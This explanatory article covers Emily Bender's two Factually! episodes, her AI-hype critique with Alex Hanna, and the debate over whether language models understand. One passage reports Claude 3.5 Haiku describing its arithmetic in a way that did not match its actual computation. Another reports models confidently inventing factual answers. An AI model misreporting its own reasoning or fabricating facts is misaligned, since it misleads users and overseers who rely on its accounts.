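# Emily Bender on Adam Conover's "Factually!", and the critique of AI hype she makes with Alex Hanna

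## The two episodes, the people in them and how they were received

*Factually!* is a podcast in which the American comedian Adam Conover interviews experts about their fields. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, has been his guest twice. She came alone in June 2022 for "The Real Problem with A.I.", and returned in April 2023 with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for "A.I. and Stochastic Parrots". ChatGPT came out between the two episodes, in November 2022. Few people outside the field had used chatbots of this kind when the first episode appeared, but by the second there was a loud public argument about them.

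Bender regularly works with the sociologist Alex Hanna on critiques of AI hype. They co-host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* and co-wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*. There is no sign that Hanna has ever been on Conover's show.

### People and terms

Conover became known for *Adam Ruins Everything*, a television series that ran from 2015 to 2019. In each episode he debunked popular misconceptions about a different topic, playing a character that the interview podcast Nobody's Ever Asked Me That (2026), in *Adam Conover*, describes as a pedantic know-it-all. His Netflix series about government, *The G Word*, came out in 2022. A guest who thinks that an industry is fooling the public therefore suits him well.

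Bender is a professor of linguistics and directs her university's master's programme in computational linguistics. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and, according to 404 Media's *ridicule as praxis with emily bender and alex hanna*, also lectures at the University of California, Berkeley. She was previously a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, according to the author notes in the record for her book with Bender. Gebru founded and runs the institute. She wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Bender and others, which prompted her departure from Google.

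That paper is about language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Given "the bill now goes to the", for example, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, with high values for "Senate" and "House" and a tiny one for "banana". Software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until there is a full answer. Companies build chatbots by training a large language model further to reply like a conversation partner. Bender and her co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning.

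Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Bender and Hanna call people who warn of this "doomers", and people who promise that powerful AI will save us "boosters". Both are labels used by opponents, and most of the people they call doomers would say that they work on, or worry about, AI safety. Bender and Hanna respond to both camps by pointing to what they call present harms, meaning damage that AI systems and their makers do now, for example to workers or to people whom software misjudges.

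### June 2022: a chatbot and an engineer

On 11 June 2022 the *Washington Post* published Nitasha Tiku's story about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA ("Language Model for Dialogue Applications") was sentient, or able to feel. Lemoine had reached this view through long conversations with LaMDA and thought it should count as a person. According to Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, he took his concerns to colleagues, Google put him on leave, and he went public. Google later fired him.

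Many people who work with such systems dismissed the idea, but *Future Matters* took the question seriously and agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comment on the affair. In an interview with The Sun Magazine, the philosopher Güven Güzeldere granted that LaMDA might be a hack but called it "a very impressive hack", and expected it to become a product that consumers would accept. Tiku, a guest on Crooked Media's *Has Google Created a Soul?* (2022), argued that people should worry less about whether AI is alive than about whether it is real enough to fool them.

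Bender was part of the press coverage from the start. *Media*, her own list of press appearances, includes Tiku's original story, BBC News on 13 June and Al Jazeera on 14 June. The *Guardian* also ran an opinion piece by her on 14 June, with a title saying that human-like programs abuse our empathy and that even Google engineers are not immune. Conover released his episode, number 162, a week later.

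In its summary, *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022), the podcast network Earwolf first asks whether the problem is artificial intelligence or how people use the term. It then lists the conversation's two themes, which are why listeners should "resist the urge to be impressed" by the promises of big technology companies and how belief in "the fantasy of A.I." could be worse than the reality.

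LaMDA does not come up in the episode's summary. Earwolf gives a release date but no recording date, so Conover and Bender may have talked before the Lemoine story broke. Even if they talked afterwards, the episode was not simply a response to Lemoine, because Bender had already made the argument that spring. On 17 April 2022 she published an essay, "Resist the Urge to be Impressed", in answer to a *New York Times Magazine* article on language models by Steven Johnson, and in May she told readers of the *Seattle Times* not to let claims of "artificial intelligence" dazzle them.

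Lemoine's case showed that the worry about mistaken belief was not hypothetical, since an engineer at the company that built the system had talked himself into seeing a person there. But his case is weaker support for the advice about being impressed. LaMDA could lack feelings entirely and still be a large technical advance, which is more or less what Güzeldere was saying, and its ability to convince an engineer is a little evidence that it was one.

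### April 2023: the stochastic parrots episode

Ten months later, ChatGPT's launch had set off what KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* calls a frenzy of promotion and investment. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper, and Bender and her co-authors criticised the letter in a statement on 31 March.

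Conover released his conversation with Bender and Gebru on 26 April. He had changed the show's format since the 2022 episode, and wrote on his website that he now had a studio equipped for video and was putting new episodes on YouTube. Bender links to a video for the 2023 episode but not for the 2022 one.

Headgum, the network that now distributes the show, calls AI one of the most divisive topics of the year in its description, *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru*. It says that even people who understand the technology are in "total disagreement about its potential impacts", and that Bender and Gebru will discuss "what everyone gets wrong about A.I."

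Those two statements are slightly at odds. If informed people disagree totally, Bender and Gebru represent one side of the disagreement, and Conover interviewed them together, about a paper they had both written, with no guest from another side. That is normal for an interview show, but it means the episode could not test their view as a debate would.

The three of them probably discussed the pause letter, since the guests had answered it less than four weeks before, but Headgum's description mentions neither the letter nor extinction. Neither network publishes a transcript alongside its description, and Bender, who marks transcripts for several other podcasts, links none for these. The descriptions give the themes of both conversations, but not which examples Bender used, what exactly Conover asked, or whether he ever pushed back. Her articles from the same months are a fair guide to what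 she thought, but they are not evidence of what she told him.

Bender's list has no *Factually!* episode with Hanna. The list is selective, so this proves little on its own, but the spring of 2025 would have been the obvious time for one. For May 2025, the month *The AI Con* came out, Bender lists more than a dozen podcast appearances, most of them about the book and many with Hanna, but none on Conover's show. Neither woman appears in the fourteen episodes from late November 2025 to late February 2026 in Earwolf's dated listing of the show, *Factually! with Adam Conover*.

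### How much of this Conover took on

Conover set out his own position in "A.I. is B.S.", a 25-minute video essay posted on YouTube in 2023, after Bender's first visit. Harrison Dupré's *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave*, a short article for the technology site Futurism, summarizes its main claims. Conover says that technology companies need more than profit. They also have to convince investors that they own something disruptive enough to dominate an industry, so they label barely functional products "AI" to raise their share price. His examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and he describes chatbots as glorified autocorrect.

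He is blunter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He calls the fear that robots will take over a "tech bro fantasy" and says its purpose is to distract the public from the real danger. In his view, companies are lying about broken technology so that customers accept a worse version of what they already had, and taking real people's work to make it.

Much of this matches the 2022 episode, including the suspicion of the term "AI" and the idea that the fantasy does the damage. The video also includes, in one sentence, the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. This doesn't prove that Conover got these points from Bender, since many critics were making them in early 2023. He says in the video that artificial intelligence is a real field of computer science that has made "major strides", and that his target is the marketing term.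 Bender criticizes the field as well. An interview with her in the Swiss weekly *WOZ* in September 2025 ran under a headline that translates as "Hype was always the modus operandi of AI research".

Conover also had a professional stake in the matter. He sat on the negotiating committee of the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, whose members went on strike on 2 May 2023, six days after the episode with Gebru. Their demands included limits on the studios' use of AI. The video begins to explain why writers would need protection from the technology if it is so bad. An employer can replace people with something worse if it is cheap and customers put up with it. I think this answer is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't depend on the claim that the products barely work, since writers would have more reason to want protection from a good product.

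Most of the later guests on AI were sceptical in some way. The journalist Ed Zitron discussed costs and unreliability in Headgum's *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media discussed the economy of mass-produced AI content in Headgum's *Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?*. The journalist Brian Merchant joined a news round-up, Headgum's *Boomers Are Wealth Hoarders, the AI Revolt, and California’s Cursed Governor’s Race*, whose blurb welcomes "the growing cultural rejection of AI" with a "whew!"

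Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whose scepticism is narrower than Bender's, appeared on the show twice. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, which its subtitle describes as a guide to telling what AI can do from what it can't, led to Headgum's *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*. In that episode they discussed products falsely labelled as AI and supposed AI that was really low-paid human labour. In Headgum's *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, they discussed their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which offers an alternative to the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence. A listener could finish these episodes doubting the extinction scenario and still believing that some AI works.

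At the end of 2025, Conover interviewed guests from outside the sceptics' circle in two consecutive weeks. Headgum's *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler*, of 24 December, features a researcher who had led product safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its description still puts present harms, namely lawsuits over users' suicides, before "unknown risks". A week later Conover spoke to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, whom he had invited expressly to challenge his "skeptical view on AI". The description of that episode starts from the idea that the technology will stay "even if" the bubble bursts, which the title of the Zitron episode had claimed was happening.

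### Reception

Little is on record about how people received the two Bender episodes. Press attention went to the video essay instead. Harrison Dupré thought that the video "goes pretty hard" and agreed that the hype cycle was real, whatever one believes about the technology, but called the comparison with autocorrect a sweeping conclusion that not everyone would accept. Conover has reported "millions of views" and half a million new subscribers for his YouTube channel, but those figures are for his first two video essays, which were about other subjects, and don't measure Bender's audience.

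Bender seems to have been content with the episodes. She keeps a separate list of pieces that she thinks got the story wrong, with her complaints attached, and neither episode of *Factually!* is on it. She also writes there that she regrets agreeing to an interview for a 2025 Vox podcast series. The News page of the website for *The AI Con* lists the 2022 episode under "Notable", next to a *New York Magazine* profile of Bender and two opinion pieces she wrote with Hanna. It does not list the 2023 episode with Gebru.

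## Stochastic parrots: whether language models understand

The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from 2021, but Bender had published the argument behind it in 2020, in "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding), written with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. Some of their colleagues had been writing that new language models such as Google's BERT understood or comprehended text, and Bender and Koller thought this was a confusion. Their paper won a prize at the field's main conference. The debate had begun with a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

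### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey, and it normally concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. They define meaning as the relation between the two, formally a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e, which takes knowledge of the situation and some guesswork about the speaker's mind.

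Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

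Small talk goes well. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks B how it turned out. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but B used to answer messages like this one with praise, so O does too. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller stress that A supplies the reply's meaning herself, because she assumes a person sent it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no similar exchange to imitate, and A discovers the deception if she survives.

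Without the animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to the intents that speakers use it to convey, and these concern things outside language.
2. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent.
3. A language model's training data contains only form.
4. Form alone doesn't hold enough information to work out how expressions relate to things outside language.
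5. So a system trained only on form cannot learn to understand.

The conclusion follows if one accepts the premises. Critics have mostly disputed the definition of meaning and the claim about how little text reveals. The octopus thought experiment makes the second claim look more obvious than it is, because O hears only two people chatting, whereas a large language model trains on much of what humanity has written about bears, sticks and weapons.

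Bender and Koller also tested the bear scenario on a real system, OpenAI's GPT-2. They prompted it with a plea for help from someone with sticks who was being chased by a bear, and it produced mostly grammatical continuations that were useless as advice. They then had it complete "Three plus five equals", looked at five attempts, and concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum. They would argue that no pure language model could.

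That was a prediction, and it had already failed by the time they presented the paper. In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text, could add numbers after seeing some worked examples. It correctly answered every two-digit addition in their test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. The octopus was supposed to get caught when asked about the bear. If a system trained on form can pass that test too, we can no longer use the thought experiment to predict what such systems will be unable to do, even if GPT-3 was still shuffling forms without knowing what a number is.

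### The 2021 paper and Gebru's departure

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used this argument as one premise in a broader case against making language models ever larger. In 2019, BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 16 gigabytes of training text. Within two years, models had grown to the size of Google's Switch-C, which had 1.6 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text.

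"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. According to the paper, the model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The text looks coherent because readers automatically imagine that someone meant something by the words when they are in a language they know.

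"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises four main worries, one of which is environmental harm. It cites an estimate that a single training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It adds that the people climate change harms first seldom benefit from the models.

Another problem is that nobody knows what is in the training data. OpenAI chose text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Attempts to clean such data can make it less varied. Google's researchers threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which would also have removed a lot of writing by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues wanted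 developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

They also feared that the field was wasting its effort. Researchers kept reporting that models had beaten tests of understanding, but careful changes to the tests showed that the models were using accidental cues. In a 2019 study they cite, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT came within a few points of untrained people at picking the assumption behind an argument. BERT had been relying on words like "not", and its accuracy fell to chance once Niven and Kao balanced the cues.

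Lastly, fluent text encourages people to trust it without good reason. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". An awkward translation might have made the officers doubt the software.

Most people first heard of the paper through an employment dispute. In November 2020, a manager told Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. By her account, the company would not say who had objected or let her discuss the objections properly. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of the review, and said she would work out a leaving date if Google refused. In an email to an internal mailing list, she also criticised how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December she said that Google had fired her.

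Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, told staff that she had resigned. He said the team had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though the rules required two weeks, and had submitted it before getting an answer. The reviewers then found that it ignored too much relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and reducing bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

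The two sides agree on most of the events. Gebru had offered to leave later, on certain terms, and Google ended her employment at once, so "resigned" is a generous description. But Dean's complaint about the literature had some merit. In 2021 a group of Google researchers that included him calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for the project it was meant to describe. The group was hardly neutral, but it had records of the hardware and method, which had been guessed at in the original estimate.

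*Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's collection of press coverage, includes reports from 3 and 4 December 2020, three months before she and her co-authors presented the paper at a conference. The paper came out under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. In her slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whose names are not on the published version.

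### Meaning

Someone who calls a chatbot a stochastic parrot may mean that it doesn't understand its own words, that it can only reproduce what it was trained on, or that nobody should have built it so large. These claims are independent. A program could prove theorems without understanding them, for example, and running it could waste electricity even if it did understand them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the critique "philosophically undead", meaning that it is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and blames the lack of a clear definition. That's a little unfair, since the 2021 paper does define the term, but few people who use the phrase have that definition in mind.

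The best-known philosophical reply to the claim about meaning rejects Bender and Koller's definition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words that nobody learns by having the thing pointed out. Understanding "prime number" means knowing how it connects with terms such as "divisor" and "whole number", and text is full of such connections. This seems right for "prime number" but less so for "coconut", since a person who knew every sentence about coconuts but could not recognize one would be missing something.

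Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words need a link to the world but deny that each speaker has to establish it. Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano have never met him and know little about him, but they still refer to him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to him in the same way. But it is hard to say what counts as belonging to the community. A real parrot that squawks "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone, and the usual explanation is that it doesn't intend to use the name as others do, which returns to Bender and Koller's question about intent.

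Even if a chatbot understands nothing, its output may still be meaningful, and the 2021 definition fails to separate the two issues. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines the view that models resemble libraries, which hold meaningful text without understanding it. According to the paper, even the crude predictors of the 1990s, which looked only at the last few words, produced meaningful text in this derivative sense. A model that coins a name for something new is a harder case for the library view, because no human author gave that name its reference.

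*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT came out, in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, has argued that thought experiments won't settle the matter and that researchers should look at what the models represent internally.

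Several groups have done so. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could tell from the numbers inside the model which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered those numbers to represent a different board, the model's next moves changed to suit that board. The model's situation was close to the octopus's, since it received only form, and it had built a representation of the game that the form came from.

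In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it produced "Sacramento". The model also added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. This was real computation, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model gave an explanation much more like parroting, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

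Other results show that these internal models can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets until it predicted them very accurately. When they tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the forces it gave fitted no sensible law, and the implied law changed from one sample to the next. Good prediction therefore doesn't prove that a model has a good world model. But the 2021 paper says that a language model's text is not grounded in *any* model of the world, and the Othello and Texas experiments are strong evidence against that.

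The premise that models train only on form is also out of date. Leading models now learn from images as well as text. Developers also have them attempt mathematics and programming problems, check the answers automatically and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. Bender and Koller had in effect allowed for this. In another of their thought experiments, a system is trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never given a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and they argue that it could not learn what the programs do. Developers now supply what that system lacked, so a model trained on the results of running millions of programs has information about what code does as well as what it looks like.

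The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the 2021 definition line by line and is less impressed by such additions. If a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, he argues, it receives the train's position as more text and responds by generating text. Yet he finds it hard to accept that the output reflects no model of the reader, because companies use people's ratings to tune it for an imagined reader. He thinks the main thing chatbots lack is intent.

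This is probably the most defensible version of the claim, since nobody has shown that a chatbot wants to tell anyone anything. Bender and colleagues also had a practical test in mind, which was whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. That test is useful, but it measures responsibility. A company could accept full legal liability for its chatbot without changing what the program understands.

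### Beyond the training data

In 2023 Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data", because that would be "expecting magic". Taken literally, this is almost a truism, since a system can't acquire information it never receives. But it has fared badly as a forecast that models would only recombine what people already knew.

The clearest counterexample concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of that assumption, with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).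 Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The algorithm could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found it before. If anything, the data would have suggested that no such algorithm existed, since a large literature took that for granted.

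"Haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of a process that ends in a valid proof of something new. A defender of the parrot description could say that the ingredients already existed, but human mathematicians build on earlier work too. A committee of physicists and mathematicians, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, made a related complaint about another computer-checked proof from OpenAI that month, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. They said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the company had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests.

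On factual questions, however, some models often give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens when a model fails to give the right answer. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model can score badly and still answer most questions correctly.

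The proofs and the wrong guesses are fairly easy to reconcile. A theorem follows from things already known, so a system that reasons well enough can reach it, and a checker can confirm the result. But reasoning can't produce an obscure bishop's birthday. If the date isn't in the training data, or appears only once or twice, the model has to look it up or decline to answer, and many models make up a plausible date instead. Bender's remark is sound for facts of this kind. The 2021 paper's warning about fluent text also applies, because the invented date reads like a real one. But the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that making up answers depends a good deal on how a company trains and tunes its model, and isn't simply inherent to language models.

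### Size

Bender and colleagues argued against ever larger models partly on research grounds. They thought it "far from clear" that beating one test after another with bigger models brought anyone closer to general language understanding, and asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path". Judged by what the systems can do, their doubts were misplaced. Larger models and more data, together with better training methods, have taken the field from GPT-3 to the proofs of 2026. It is harder to say what researchers would have found with smaller, well-documented datasets in more languages, because comparatively few people got the money to try.

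The most striking environmental figure in "Stochastic Parrots" was far too high, though data centres' total electricity use has since grown a great deal. "Stochastic Parrots" was also right to ask who benefits and who is harmed, which better benchmark scores don't show.

Their advice about documenting training data has held up best. In 2020 OpenAI at least listed the collections of text that went into GPT-3. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore often can't check whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or repeated one from its training data, which makes it harder to settle whether language models understand.

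### What the authors now say the phrase covers

By 2026 people were using the phrase loosely enough that both Bender and Mitchell published explanations of it. On 30 June *IEEE Spectrum* also ran an interview with Bender, with a headline in which she "sets the record straight". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell's essay, "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", separates language models, which the phrase describes, from whole AI systems, which it doesn't, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. The post agrees that people humanise AI too readily but questions whether the phrase was originally meant to make that point.

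The 2021 paper gives Mitchell's reading a good deal of support. It defines language models narrowly, as systems trained to predict strings, and the passages around the famous sentence are largely about readers who see a mind behind the words. But if "stochastic parrot" describes only the string predictor, it is little help in assessing a chatbot that can search the web, run code and check its own proofs. Bender has applied the phrase more broadly. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she said, in a discussion of products like ChatGPT, that the image is meant to emphasize the systems' lack of understanding.

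## AI hype: what Bender and Hanna mean by it and how they attack it

Bender's argument about parrots concerns only language models. Together, she and Hanna criticize nearly everything that companies sell as AI, and the way executives, researchers and journalists talk about it.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as puffing up a person, product or technique that you supposedly must buy or invest in early or miss out. AI hype is the repeated message that certain statistical methods will change the world and leave behind anyone who doesn't use them. Like all marketing, it sells things, but it also ties the sale to an old fantasy about machines with minds.

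So hype needs both an exaggeration and some pressure to act on it. A researcher who misreads a test result and then corrects it has exaggerated, but hasn't pressured anyone to buy. Nor is it hype when an optimist with nothing to sell expects far better systems in ten years and gives reasons. Fraud is harder to separate from hype. A con normally requires a seller who knows the claims are false, but Bender and Hanna say that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is that they can sell the product that way. Hype therefore includes sincere claims that no court would call fraud, which makes "con", the word in their title The AI Con, a stronger accusation than their definition supports.

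In Bender and Hanna's typical case, someone oversells a system, people use it as advertised, and somebody gets hurt. In November 2022, Meta promoted its model Galactica as able to summarize papers and write scientific code. Scientists quickly found it inventing citations, and the demonstration lasted three days. Another of their examples fits this pattern less well. In August 2020, thousands of British students who couldn't sit their A-levels received grades from an algorithm that used their schools' past results, and the government backed down after protests. This was a bad use of a formula, but officials could adopt it without believing that machines think.

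### The word "AI"

Bender and Hanna regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, traces the term to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. McCarthy wanted a label that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and distance him from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. When AI later fell out of fashion, companies sold translation and speech software without the label. They revived it in the 2010s, when investors' money returned.

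The label "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and write text. Bender and Hanna worry that people's trust in one will carry over to another. Someone who has had a fluent conversation with a chatbot may be readier to accept a program used to decide who gets welfare benefits, although the two may have nothing in common. They prefer to say "automation" and name the task, which may be making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending them, converting speech or text from one form to another, or generating text and images. They call a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine".

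This is good advice for a buyer. A hospital manager will learn more by asking what a program takes in and puts out than whether it is intelligent. But part of the argument is out of date. Bender writes in the encyclopedia that the systems called AI are separate and built for their own purposes, so the impression of one flexible learner is an illusion. That is true of protein prediction and face matching, but a single commercial chatbot can now translate, transcribe speech, describe photographs and write programs. Calling this "automation" doesn't describe what is new about it.

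### Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000

Bender and Hanna met online in 2020 and wrote two papers with three other researchers about how AI researchers handle data and test their systems. One paper, led by Deb Raji, takes its title from a *Sesame Street* book. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and his visit ends at a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and her co-authors argued that no benchmark can cover everything, so a high score can't show that a system has general ability.

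The podcast came out of a group chat in which Bender, Hanna and some friends made fun of bad claims. Margaret Mitchell suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters heckle terrible science-fiction films. Hanna loved the show, but Bender had never seen it, as she told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023). A few months after Mitchell's suggestion, Bender found a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, that would take an hour to read and was too long to rebut on Twitter. She and Hanna streamed their reading of it live in August 2022, expecting to finish in about an hour, but needed three sessions. The podcast was still running in November 2026, when *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) covered leading Democrats' interest in AI safety.

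Episode 18, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), is a fair example. The hosts go through a magazine article by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, who argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, has already arrived. One host reads a sentence or paragraph aloud and both object to it, while a live audience comments. Bender stops at a passing remark that humans often show the same flaws as the models. She complains that it equates people with machines in a subordinate clause, where readers have no chance to disagree.

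The article lists five ways in which models are general, including the range of tasks they perform. The hosts respond with the researcher David Schlangen's distinction between describing a task loosely, as "translating language", and specifying it with a set of inputs, the expected outputs and a way of scoring. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give only loose descriptions, so a reader can't tell how well the models do any of the tasks. They also write that models could "in principle" handle any sense or movement, which Bender calls "a citation to the future". She is more generous about translation between two languages for which a model has seen no paired examples. She explains why it might partly work, but says she wouldn't rely on it where accuracy matters.

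These objections are good against the article but weaker against its conclusion. Bender dismisses the models' range of topics as mimicry that "isn't necessarily worth anything", but the hosts would have had to test a model to show that, and the format isn't meant for testing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that models performed competently on new tasks they hadn't been trained for. After the proofs of 2026, that claim looks much stronger than the hosts allowed.

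Bender and Hanna call their method "ridicule as praxis". Bender told GeekWire that laughing at ridiculous claims gets people into the habit of not accepting them. This is plausible, because much of the pressure in AI hype is social. People are afraid of seeming behind the times, and a joke relieves that fear faster than a cited rebuttal does. But mockery works about equally well on true and false claims, so a listener who laughs still has to find out whether the claim is wrong. Bender and Hanna address this by checking the sources as they go, which is the more valuable half of their show.

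### The book

In *The AI Con*, written in late 2024, Bender and Hanna argue that a few well-placed companies are getting rich by taking other people's creative work, data and labour and replacing good services with imitations, while talk of intelligence hides what they are doing. One chapter extends the charge to doomers as well as boosters.

Hanna says AI won't take your job but will make it "shittier". Employers lay people off, then hire them or others on worse terms to fix the machine's output. Bender's encyclopedia article describes translators who lost their ordinary commissions and were instead offered work correcting machine translations, for less money but without a matching drop in effort. Customers never see some of the other workers involved, such as the remote drivers who, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con*, usually help "driverless" taxis.

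In medicine and public services, Bender and Hanna fear that people who can't get a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer will be given a program instead. Machine translation can do well on newspapers in a few major languages but fail badly on an asylum seeker's account in a minority dialect. Hanna told Hendrix in 2023 about an American eating disorder hotline whose staff formed a union and then lost their jobs to a chatbot named Tessa, which failed to give sound advice.

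Bender said in the Because Language episode *The A.I. Con* that most working artists live on jobs like illustrating magazine articles, and that image generators are taking those jobs. Artists also learn their craft through these jobs, so without them some would never make the celebrated work they would have made later. One interviewer wondered why companies make art machines when she would rather have a better autocorrect. Hanna answered that nobody could justify the industry's enormous investments with autocorrect, whereas a machine that seems creative looks intelligent.

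In Hendrix's *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), Bender set out questions for judging a product. She first asks what the system automates, what goes in and what comes out, and whether the input could contain enough information to produce the output. A recording of speech contains enough to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face doesn't contain enough to tell whether someone is a criminal, because facial features don't show criminality. She then asks whose labour went into the system, whether the training data resemble the situation at hand, and whether anyone has tested the system for this use. Finally, she asks why anybody wants to automate the task, who benefits, who might be harmed and what recourse those people would have.

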